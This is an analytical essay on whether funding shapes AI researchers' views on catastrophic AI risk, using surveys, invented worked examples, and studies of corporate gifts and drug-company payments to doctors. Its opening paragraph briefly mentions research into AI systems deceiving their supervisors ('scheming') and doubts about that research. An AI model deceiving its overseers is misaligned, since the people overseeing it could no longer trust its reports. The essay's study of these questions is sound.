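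Errors are harder to discover in AI safety research than in cardiology. Cardiologists could count deaths in a trial, which gave them an answer ten years after Lown's proposal. Expert opinion about extinction can't be tested that way, so a bias in it could last much longer. Researchers can test smaller claims, such as whether an AI system deceives the people supervising it, but selection may affect these tests too. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a group of researchers who worry that most papers claiming to find such "scheming" come from a small, close-knit set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon and may be reading too much into what they see. The group compares this work to the ape language research of 50 years ago, which suffered from similar problems.

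### Who gets heard

Another example with invented numbers shows how much selection can change public debate. Suppose 100 of a field's 1,000 researchers are concerned about catastrophic risk, and a donor funds 30 of those 100. Funded researchers speak publicly with probability 0.8, because they have staff, time and invitations, and everyone else does so with probability 0.1.

| Group | Researchers | Probability of speaking | Expected number heard |
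|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned and funded | 30 | 0.8 | 24 |
| Concerned, not funded | 70 | 0.1 | 7 |
| Not concerned | 900 | 0.1 | 90 |

Of the 121 people the public hears about, 31 are concerned, or 26 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the field as a whole. All 121 say what they believe, and the donor hasn't changed anybody's opinion. The public gets a false impression only because the donor chose which researchers its grants would amplify. If it had picked 30 of the 1,000 at random, the public would still have heard about 121 people, but only about 12 of them would have been concerned.

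Ignoring everyone with a grant would correct for this too much. It would leave 97 speakers, of whom 7, or about 7 per cent, are concerned. That figure is too low because the donor chose all 30 grantees from the concerned group. A better correction gives more weight to people who were less likely to speak. Each funded speaker then stands for 1.25 researchers and each unfunded speaker for ten, which gives the true figure of 100 in 1,000. In practice nobody knows how likely each person was to speak, so a reader can only guess at the weights.

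Funding for unconcerned researchers could also restore the balance. If AI companies' money made 270 of the 900 unconcerned researchers as likely to speak as the donor's grantees, the public would hear from 310 people, 10 per cent of whom would be concerned. The public would then have an accurate idea of expert opinion, even though more than three quarters of the speakers had a backer with a stake in the issue.

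### How newcomers arrive

The field in this example never changes, but real fields gain new members, and in Holman and Bruner's model newcomers tend to copy funded people. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They analyse four activities that sustain it: online community-building through forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

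Ahmed and colleagues introduce the idea with an imaginary computer science student who wants to understand the ethics of AI. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and decides to make a career of reducing AI risk. She ends up at a technology company building language models, and in her spare time reads safety papers that people post on the same forums. Ahmed and colleagues think the spread of such people through companies, universities and policy organisations gives the community lasting influence, and that the grants FTX's Future Fund made in 2022 strengthened that influence.

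The student was curious when she joined the group and concerned when she left, so the group may have persuaded her. A prize could also persuade an engineer who enters for the money and has to read the arguments to compete. But the student chose to join, and students who found the subject silly presumably stayed away. Without knowing what members thought when they arrived, an outsider can't tell how much of a group's agreement comes from persuasion and how much from who chose to join.

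Donors also pay for much of the training. A small circle of donors close to effective altruism funds MATS, which matches new safety researchers with mentors, and similar programmes. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer compares its admission rate to Harvard's. MATS could choose purely on talent and still pass on its mentors' assumptions, much as newcomers in the simulation pick up their trainers' methods.

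Ahmed and colleagues describe one community in depth and mostly leave others aside, so their study can't show that AI safety shapes its newcomers more than other fields do. Computer vision, for example, also has mentors, prizes and online discussion.

### What twenty agreeing experts are worth

People who argue that AI is dangerous often list eminent researchers who agree. Such a list is some evidence, but its length can mislead. In the invented field, someone could list 20 concerned experts even though 90 per cent of researchers are unconcerned. The list is also weaker evidence if the experts on it got their views from the same sources.

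Statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose that *n* experts each estimate the danger, that they are equally accurate, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. A correlation of 0 means that one expert's mistake tells us nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they all make the same mistake. When errors are unrelated, averaging the estimates divides the variance (a measure of the typical size of the error) by *n*. When they are correlated, they cancel out less well, and the average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

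effective number of voices = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Twenty experts with a correlation of 0.3 count as 20 divided by 6.7, or about three, independent experts. Adding more people of the same kind hardly helps. A thousand would count as about 3.3, which is roughly the limit for any number of them, 1 divided by *r*. The twenty-first expert adds less than a fiftieth of an independent expert, whereas an equally good expert whose errors were unrelated to the others' would add a whole one.

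The correlation in the formula is between errors, not opinions. If 20 doctors all see the same fracture on an X-ray, they may agree because the bone is broken. Concerned AI researchers may likewise agree because the danger is real. A reader should discount their agreement only to the extent that they would probably have made the same mistake if the danger weren't real.

The 0.3 figure is invented, and there seems to be no good estimate for AI researchers. The correlation is unlikely to be zero, since Bengio, for example, drew on both Russell and Hinton. Such influence doesn't depend on grants, so researchers who had never taken any safety money could still share most of their errors. The formula also applies to experts who are reassuring about AI risk. Twenty researchers who work for the same company and learned the same methods may also count as about three.

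### Three surveys with very different answers

A survey can reach researchers who would never write an article or sign a letter. If it selects people by their publications, a donor's choice of grantees does not directly affect who is asked. Three recent surveys of AI researchers have nevertheless produced results that people on both sides can cite.

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley group led by Katja Grace, which ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results, from people who had published at six leading AI venues. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field surveyed a much smaller group, mostly authors from one of those venues. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan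 and colleagues at University College London wrote to almost 100,000 people who had published on AI and related subjects, and got answers from 92 countries.

| Survey | Answers | Share of those invited | What respondents were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 | 2,778, of whom 1,321 got this question | About 14% | The probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
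| Field, published January 2025 | 111 | About 10% | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agreed |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, summer 2024 | 4,260, of whom 3,718 answered this question | About 4% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |

One person could consistently give all three typical answers. A researcher who puts the probability of extinction at 5 per cent would agree that her colleagues should be concerned, since that is a high chance of everyone dying. But if she were asked what worried her most, she might well write "fake videos" because she had recently seen one, and the London team would then count her among the 97 per cent.

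The 3 per cent figure therefore shows how many researchers put extinction first, not how many worry about it at all. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers by hand and put another 4 per cent under "alignment and control" and 1 per cent under "disempowerment". Together the three categories cover at most about 8 per cent of respondents, since one answer could fall under several headings. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, warns that the 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story" (Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Still, the respondents were not, on the whole, frightened. Malicious use was the most common concern, at only 11 per cent, and 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

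Field's 78 per cent (77 in his table of results) is also easy to misread. Of the same respondents, 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Holding both views is reasonable, but "78 per cent of experts are worried" would describe it badly. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the survey. Even if all ten were among the 78 per cent, removing them would lower the result only to about 75 per cent.

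The numbers people give in answer to the AI Impacts question depend heavily on its wording. Grace and colleagues tested this by giving different versions to randomly chosen groups. Respondents estimated that machines could probably do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116, though the two sound nearly the same. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a one in ten chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A median of 5 per cent is probably better read as "unlikely, but not negligible" than as a measurement.

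### Who answered, and who didn't

In all three surveys, most of the people invited did not take part. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but they analysed answers from about 4 per cent of those invited. The 14 per cent response rate for AI Impacts is an estimate based on the roughly 20,000 invitations reported in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

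Who takes part in a survey can strongly affect the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll that asked an audience at Harvard nearly the same question as AI Impacts. The median answer before the event was around 50 per cent, ten times the figure for the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. This may be because the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, though the slightly different wording and two more years of AI progress may also have contributed.

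Suppose 40 per cent of respondents to the AI Impacts survey saw at least a one in ten chance of extinction or something as bad, and people with this view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. Then about 25 per cent of all those invited would hold it. Even after this large correction, thousands of researchers would take the danger seriously, and safety donors can't have funded more than a small part of them. The survey could also be biased in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

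Critics of AI Impacts object more specifically that AI safety philanthropies pay the surveys' authors. Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds have both supported the group. In 2015 Grace expected the group's award from the Future of Life Institute and $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute to pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016, the year of its first survey. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking experts for a probability of extinction hides how uncertain they are and gives them no way to raise other worries.

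Grace told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should ask them. She said she could perhaps "denounce EA", but that she had also written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. She called her colleagues' beliefs "more all over the place than people think".

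This is a fair reply to the charge that her group wants a particular result. It doesn't quite answer the charge about money, because donors didn't need to influence the questions. They could fund a group that already wanted to ask about extinction, and a group that preferred to ask about privacy would have had to find other donors. That charge doesn't extend to the answers to those questions, which came from thousands of people whom AI Impacts didn't choose for their opinions.

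But the questions may have affected who replied. Thomas Dietterich, who won a grant in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round, was invited but declined after reading the questions, many of which he thought took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered them and later regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she rarely does extra work for strangers, and she suspects the people who reply are more junior. She also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. If many sceptics reacted as Dietterich did, the published figures overstate researchers' concern, even though everyone who replied was sincere.

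## Patterns that would count against independence, and how to test for them

Selection can fill public debate with researchers who were already worried, without changing anyone's mind. Critics who say that money created the worry therefore need evidence that grants changed researchers' views. Six patterns would be evidence of this, though each also has innocent explanations. Some patterns are stronger evidence than others, mainly because their innocent explanations are easier to rule out.

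### Six patterns, strongest first

The best evidence would come from comparing researchers who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. Suppose a funder scores proposals out of 100 and pays for those that reach 70. Applicants who score 71 and 69 are much alike, and luck largely decides which of them gets the money. If 30 per cent of the narrow winners call the risk serious three years later and only 12 per cent of the narrow losers do, the grants probably caused the difference. The same gap could appear without the grants changing anyone's views if someone at the funder raised sympathetic applicants' scores to 70. Comparing what both groups had said before the decision would show whether the winners were already more worried. Winners also have more time and staff for public speaking, so it is better to ask everyone the same question than to count their articles.

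It would be almost as damaging if grantees' views changed when their funder's did. Imagine that a funder of work on runaway AI gets a new director, who thinks the real danger is a small group using AI to seize power. Within a year, most of its grantees are warning about coups, while researchers with other donors are not. Money is the obvious explanation, because the funder changed its view when it got a new director, not in response to news about AI. Real cases would seldom be so clear, because funders usually change their minds in response to events that their grantees can see too, and sometimes the grantees change first and persuade the funder. Precise dates would show whose views changed first, and comparing the grantees with those of other donors would show how much the news alone changed researchers' views.

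The third pattern is concern that appears soon after a grant while similar unfunded colleagues stay unconcerned. Bengio's record doesn't fit, since he became alarmed nearly six years after his grant, and Hinton became alarmed at the same time without a comparable one. Where the pattern does appear, the funder may have noticed people who were already changing their minds. A grantmaker can hear a professor's doubts at seminars a year before the public does. We can test for this by checking whether grantees were already growing more worried than their colleagues before the money came. Private doubts often leave no record, so the check is imperfect, and the pattern is weaker evidence than a gap between applicants who narrowly won grants and those who narrowly missed them.

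Concern that fades when the money stops is harder to interpret, because funders also drop researchers who have already lost interest. A fair test needs a funder that stopped paying for reasons unrelated to the researchers' views, as happened when FTX collapsed.

If a researcher expressed alarm in public and doubt in private, that would damage their credibility but would not show that a donor was responsible. The two views may not even conflict, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent can campaign hard against it and still tell a friend that things will probably be fine. An anonymous survey of funded and unfunded researchers could help with both problems if it asked them to estimate the same probability that they estimate in public.

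Larger shifts after larger grants are the weakest evidence of the six patterns. A funder naturally gives most to the people it finds most committed, and a large grant pays for more staff to publicise what the researcher already thought. Grant size would be more informative if something unrelated to the researcher's views had determined it, such as the price of computing that year. A simple test is to compare grant size with what researchers said before they received the money, because a correlation there would show that the funder was rewarding commitment.

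Even the strongest of these patterns wouldn't prove corruption. If a grant paid for the reading that persuaded a researcher that AI was dangerous, she would fail the funding test but might understand the subject better than colleagues who passed.

### Connections that show very little

Critics more often cite connections that are easier to find, such as a grant made after the researcher voiced concern. Russell's grant for his Berkeley centre is an example. Funders look for people who agree with them, so we would expect a later grant whether or not the concern was independent, and its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

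A grant to the researcher's university is usually even weaker evidence against independence. A Berkeley chemist who worries about AI gained nothing obvious from the funding of Russell's centre. The grant might count against her independence only if the money reached her own group, or if someone who controlled her job cared about the funding.

A shared conference is similarly weak evidence. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) found that at least two large technology companies had sponsored NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, at the highest level every year since 2015. If attendance counted as a financial tie, nearly everyone in the field would be tied to these companies. A researcher could still have first heard the argument about AI risk at a conference, but only her own notes or recollections could show that, and it would be evidence about her independence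 from the network, not from funding.

### Corporate gifts and federal rules

Economists have studied the order of gifts and statements with much better data. American agencies must accept comments on the regulations they propose, which leaves a dated record of what thousands of companies and non-profits told the government. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with gifts from the charitable foundations of large American companies.

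One of their examples shows why a single case is weak evidence of influence. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, a non-profit that helps poor and minority families get credit and housing. The next year both objected to a proposed mortgage rule, partly because it would lead to large down payments. The grant may have influenced Greenlining, but the group also had its own reason to object, because large down payments make it harder for poor families to buy homes.

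Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair of a company and a non-profit with the same pair in other years, which controls for any lasting similarity between them, such as a drug company and a hospital charity both caring about health rules. In an average year, a given pair had a 0.175 per cent chance of commenting on the same rule. That chance was 0.133 percentage points, or 76 per cent, higher when there had been a gift that year or the year before. The increase was still 46 per cent after they allowed for years in which either party was unusually active.

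A company might also have rewarded a non-profit for a comment it had already made. To test for this reverse causation, Bertrand and colleagues looked at gifts made in the year after the comments. In their strictest comparison, these later gifts had no association with commenting on the same rules, whereas earlier gifts did. Like anyone studying AI researchers, they had imprecise dates. They knew only the year of each comment, so a comment in January and a gift in June would look simultaneous. When they separated the years, gifts from the previous year strongly predicted shared commenting, and gifts from the same year predicted it only weakly.

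The evidence that gifts changed what the non-profits argued is weaker. Bertrand and colleagues used software to compare the wording of comments, and found that those of a non-profit and its donor were more alike after a recent gift. The difference was small, at 6 per cent of a standard deviation, and chance would produce one as large slightly less than one time in ten. Later gifts showed no such association, but when the model included both recent and later gifts, the association with recent gifts was generally not statistically significant. The researchers also measured how negative the comments were, and found no sign that the non-profits' attitudes to a rule had moved towards their donors'.

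So the gifts seem to have affected which subjects the non-profits spoke about, but it is less clear that they changed what the non-profits thought. Bertrand and colleagues offer two interpretations. In one, comments are for sale. In the other, which they call facilitation, the company finds a group that happens to agree with it and gives it the means to speak. They note that facilitation would require companies to target gifts very precisely, at the moment when a non-profit agreed with them on a particular issue, but they can't rule it out.

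*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that about 6 per cent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. So even among donors with an obvious commercial interest, most gifts probably had some other purpose.

### Drug companies and the doctors they pay

The evidence of influence is stronger in medicine. *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs* reports that earlier research consistently found an association between payments and prescribing, and that several studies strongly suggest the association is causal. American doctors receive more than $2 billion a year in personal payments from drug and device companies, most often as meals, travel and fees for speaking or consulting.

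Zezza and Bachhuber (2018), in *Payments from drug companies to physicians are associated with higher volume*, followed 6,322 doctors who received payments related to opioid painkillers in 2014 and 2015 but none in the second half of 2013, when the records begin. On average, each doctor received only $251 in total. They matched these doctors with unpaid ones in the same state and specialty who had prescribed similar amounts of opioids in 2013, and compared how each group's prescribing changed.

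| Average yearly spending on each doctor's opioid prescriptions | 2013 | 2014–2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid doctors | $30,444 | $38,468 | +$8,024 |
| Matched unpaid doctors | $30,191 | $32,043 | +$1,852 |

The paid doctors' spending rose by about $6,170 more than the unpaid doctors'. Comparing the two groups' changes in this way, a method called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the payments both groups would have changed by the same amount. Zezza and Bachhuber couldn't test this assumption for these doctors because they had only one earlier year of data. They could test it for another 8,669 doctors, whose payments began in 2015. Before the payments, those doctors' prescribing had changed in much the same way as their matched colleagues', and afterwards their spending rose by about $1,000 more.

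Larger payments went with larger increases in the cost of doctors' opioid prescriptions, from about $900 for doctors who received less than $45 to about $52,000 for those who received $327 or more. Zezza and Bachhuber take this as a sign of causation, but it is weak evidence because the companies may have spent most on doctors whose opioid prescribing was growing anyway. The best-paid doctors' prescriptions already cost about $50,500 a year in 2013, compared with $30,000 for the unpaid group.

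Zezza and Bachhuber also checked spending on antibiotics, which a payment from an opioid manufacturer shouldn't affect. Among the doctors paid in both years, antibiotic spending also rose relative to the comparison group. Perhaps these doctors were getting busier, in which case part of the opioid increase was unrelated to the payments. The data gave only the year of each prescription, so Zezza and Bachhuber could not confirm that payments came before the extra prescriptions within that year.

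Another study shows why concern that outlasts a grant is weak evidence of independence. *Bias amplification in the g-computation algorithm for time-varying treatments* reports that doctors who received opioid payments in 2016 but not in 2017 still prescribed opioids at a rate about 7 per cent higher in 2018 than doctors paid in neither year. For doctors paid only in 2017, the rate was about 4 per cent higher. Either the influence lasted after the payments stopped, or the companies had first approached doctors who would have prescribed more anyway. Both estimates were several percentage points higher before the study adjusted for payments related to other drugs.

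Grants may also affect grantees' unpaid colleagues, which would make those colleagues a poor comparison group. Agha and Zeltzer (2022), in *Drug Diffusion through Peer Networks*, found that after a company paid a doctor in connection with a drug that prevents blood clots, the doctor's peers prescribed more of it too. Over three years, payments raised prescriptions of the marketed drugs by 23 per cent, and a quarter of that increase came through peers. If safety grants worked like this, comparing grantees with their colleagues would understate the grants' effect. For example, if a grant raised the share of people concerned by 12 percentage points among grantees and 4 among their colleagues, the comparison would show an effect of only 8 points.

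### What carries over to beliefs about AI

The methods apply to AI researchers better than the numbers do. The usual argument about these researchers compares two dates in one career. Following the same people over time, matching them with others who were similar beforehand, and using later gifts as a check would all improve on it.

Both studies measured actions rather than beliefs. A doctor can prescribe a drug without thinking well of it, and a non-profit's comments are not a record of its staff's beliefs. Both studies also had many observations of the same people or organisations, since doctors, for example, write prescriptions constantly. A professor may change her mind about extinction only once in her life, which leaves very little to compare.

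Research grants also differ from drug companies' payments to doctors. A grant pays for students and equipment over several years, and losing it can end a project, whereas the 8,669 doctors whose opioid payments began in 2015 received an average of about $40. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that grants have far more influence, because drug companies make these payments to promote their drugs, and the doctors may have responded to the promotion rather than the money. Safety grants can also come with persuasion. Open Philanthropy planned regular conversations with Bengio as part of his grant, so even a well-measured effect of such grants would leave open whether the money or the conversations caused it.

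Small payments seem to have affected what many doctors did, even though doctors are well paid. At the least, this evidence undermines researchers' common defence that they are too well paid, or too principled, for a modest sum to affect them.

### A feasible study of AI researchers

One test could match each of 200 researchers who received their first safety grant between 2018 and 2023 with two researchers who had never received one. The matched researchers should work in the same subfield and have similar seniority, company funding and earlier statements about AI. They should also come from departments without safety-funded groups, to limit the influence of peers.

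An assistant would collect all public statements by these 600 people about AI's dangers from three years before the grant to three years after it, using the same dates for the matched researchers. The assistant would remove names, dates, mentions of funders and other clues such as "since ChatGPT". Two coders who didn't know which researchers had grants would then rate each extract on the four-level scale. All 600 would also answer the same confidential questions, because some people never speak publicly about the subject and grantees may be invited to speak more often.

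Suppose that 10 per cent of both groups called the risk serious before the grants. If the figure then rose to 30 per cent among grantees and 15 per cent among the others, the extra 15 points would count heavily against independence from funding. Chance would hardly ever produce so large a gap in a study of this size. If both groups rose to about 15 per cent, or if concern had been rising faster among grantees before the grants, the critics' case would be much weaker. A gap of 3 points could easily be chance, so the study couldn't exclude a small effect. Whoever runs the study should publish these thresholds before anyone codes a statement.

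Two checks from the earlier research would help. Grants that researchers received only after the study period shouldn't predict how their views changed during it. If they do, funders were selecting people whose views were already changing. The coders could also rate statements on an unrelated subject, such as facial recognition, which would serve the same purpose as antibiotics did in the earlier research. If grantees became more outspoken about that too, the money may have made them more outspoken in general without changing what they thought about extinction.

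With a funder's help, the study could also compare applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed out. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 round would be too small for this. Even if 11 of its 37 winners later became concerned, compared with 4 of the 37 applicants ranked just below them, chance alone could produce the gap about one time in twenty. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call was much larger. A funder planning a similar call could ask applicants for permission to share their scores and contact them later, whether or not they won.

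It isn't clear whether anyone has done such a study, though existing work covers parts of it. Abdalla and Abdalla counted professors' funding but did not record their views on catastrophe. The surveys of AI researchers by Grace, Field and O'Donovan collected views but were not designed to follow people before and after a grant.

### Researchers who dismiss the risk

The same tests apply to researchers who take money from technology companies and are not worried about AI risk. Abdalla and Abdalla looked up every tenure-track computer science professor at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish from public information, 77 had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. They could not establish the funding of another 118, so the true share could be anywhere from 29 to 73 per cent, though the usual summary is "about half".

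| Professors with known funding | Company grant or award | Any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 | 125 of 148 |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 | 75 of 85 |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 of 33 | 32 of 33 |

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that this money can change what researchers study even if nobody intends it to, because professors who need grants will shape their work to suit whoever pays. That is plausible, but their count measures only how common the funding is. It covers whole careers without dates, so none of these records can be classed as statement-first or grant-first. Professors who had published on AI ethics were also no more likely to have company grants than AI professors in general, at 58 per cent in both cases. The widest measure is even less useful for explaining why some people criticise the companies and others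 don't, because 32 of the 33 have that tie.

A professor who wins a Google research award in 2019 and calls the fear of extinction a distraction in 2023 is in much the same position as a safety grantee who becomes alarmed four years after an award. She may have held this view all along, since most AI researchers were not greatly worried and companies tend to support people who are enthusiastic about the technology. The test is whether she was more worried before the award, and whether similar applicants who just missed one also became dismissive. For Yann LeCun, who worked for Facebook, later Meta, for more than a decade, the most useful statements would be those he made before the company hired him in 2013.

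Companies also differ in what they want researchers to say. By 2026 some leading AI companies were themselves talking about slowing development, so a researcher hoping to please one of them might sound worried rather than reassuring. The record would need to include each company's position at the time, as well as the amount it gave.

Companies themselves sometimes cite a critic's funding as a reason to doubt the criticism. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that Google once did this to a campaign group that had money from Oracle, a rival. Anyone who accepts this argument against Oracle's grantees should also accept it against those of Google and Open Philanthropy.

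### Speaking against one's own interest

Some evidence points towards independence. Courts give special weight to a statement that harms the person who made it, since few people would invent one. An AI researcher whose salary and shares depend on rapid progress seems to make such a statement by calling for governments to be able to slow it.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies appeared to do so. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned that progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control AI systems. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to pace the automation of AI research.

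Their employers' approval counts against the signatories' independence, because employees who sign the same letter as their bosses put their jobs at little risk. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed that development might need pacing and that Anthropic was glad to see broad agreement. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer.

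A signature is weaker evidence of concern when the signer's employer approves of the letter, as an invented example shows. Suppose that when an employer disapproves, 20 per cent of employees who think the danger serious sign, and 2 per cent of the others do. Worried employees are then ten times as likely to sign as the others. If the employer approves, 50 per cent of the worried employees might sign, and 25 per cent of the others. There are many more signatures, but worried employees are only twice as likely to sign as the others.

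The letter also called only for tools that governments might use later, not for a slowdown, and any international limit would bind competitors as well. The signatories complained that no company can slow down alone without losing ground. An agreement that held everyone back might therefore do little harm to a leading company or even protect its lead, so the letter may not have been against some signatories' interests.

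The people who signed did not all hold the same view. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, concludes that many employees of these companies are "terrified" of what may happen. But he also praises the wording for letting people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks, so their signatures are poor evidence that they are terrified.

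The objection is weaker for some signatories than for others. The companies made their statements in response to the letter, so some early signers may not have known what their employers would say. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not responded when Gold's article appeared. A junior engineer at either company therefore had less protection than one at Anthropic. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, but someone so senior has more freedom to disagree in public. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is better evidence of sincerity than any of these signatures because he gave up his shares.

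Even a statement that goes against its signatories' own interests doesn't show where they first picked up their worries. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, and anyone compiling its history would want to know who funds them.

### Which kind of independence each pattern tests

The table lists the six patterns in order of strength, followed by statements against interest and the weaker connections.

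| Pattern | Meaning of independence it mainly bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow winners become more concerned than narrow losers | Independent of funding | Whether the grant put pressure on them or gave them time to learn |
| Views follow the funder's change of mind | Independent of funding; also evidentially independent, since grantees may be repeating the funder's errors | Whether the same news moved both |
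| Concern appears soon after a grant, but not among similar unfunded colleagues | Independent of funding | Whether the funder chose people who were already changing |
| Concern fades when the money stops | Independent of funding, for the later persistence of the concern | Whether money produced the concern originally |
| Private doubts beside public alarm | Evidentially independent, since a warning the speaker doubts adds little | Whether donors, colleagues or audiences caused the difference |
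| Larger grants go with larger shifts | Independent of funding, weakly | Whether the most committed people received the most money |
| A costly statement against financial interest | Independent of funding, in the researcher's favour | Where she learned the concern |
| One shared conference | Independent of the network, weakly | Whether she heard the argument there or already knew it |
| Any later grant, or a grant to her university | None, without further evidence | Almost everything |
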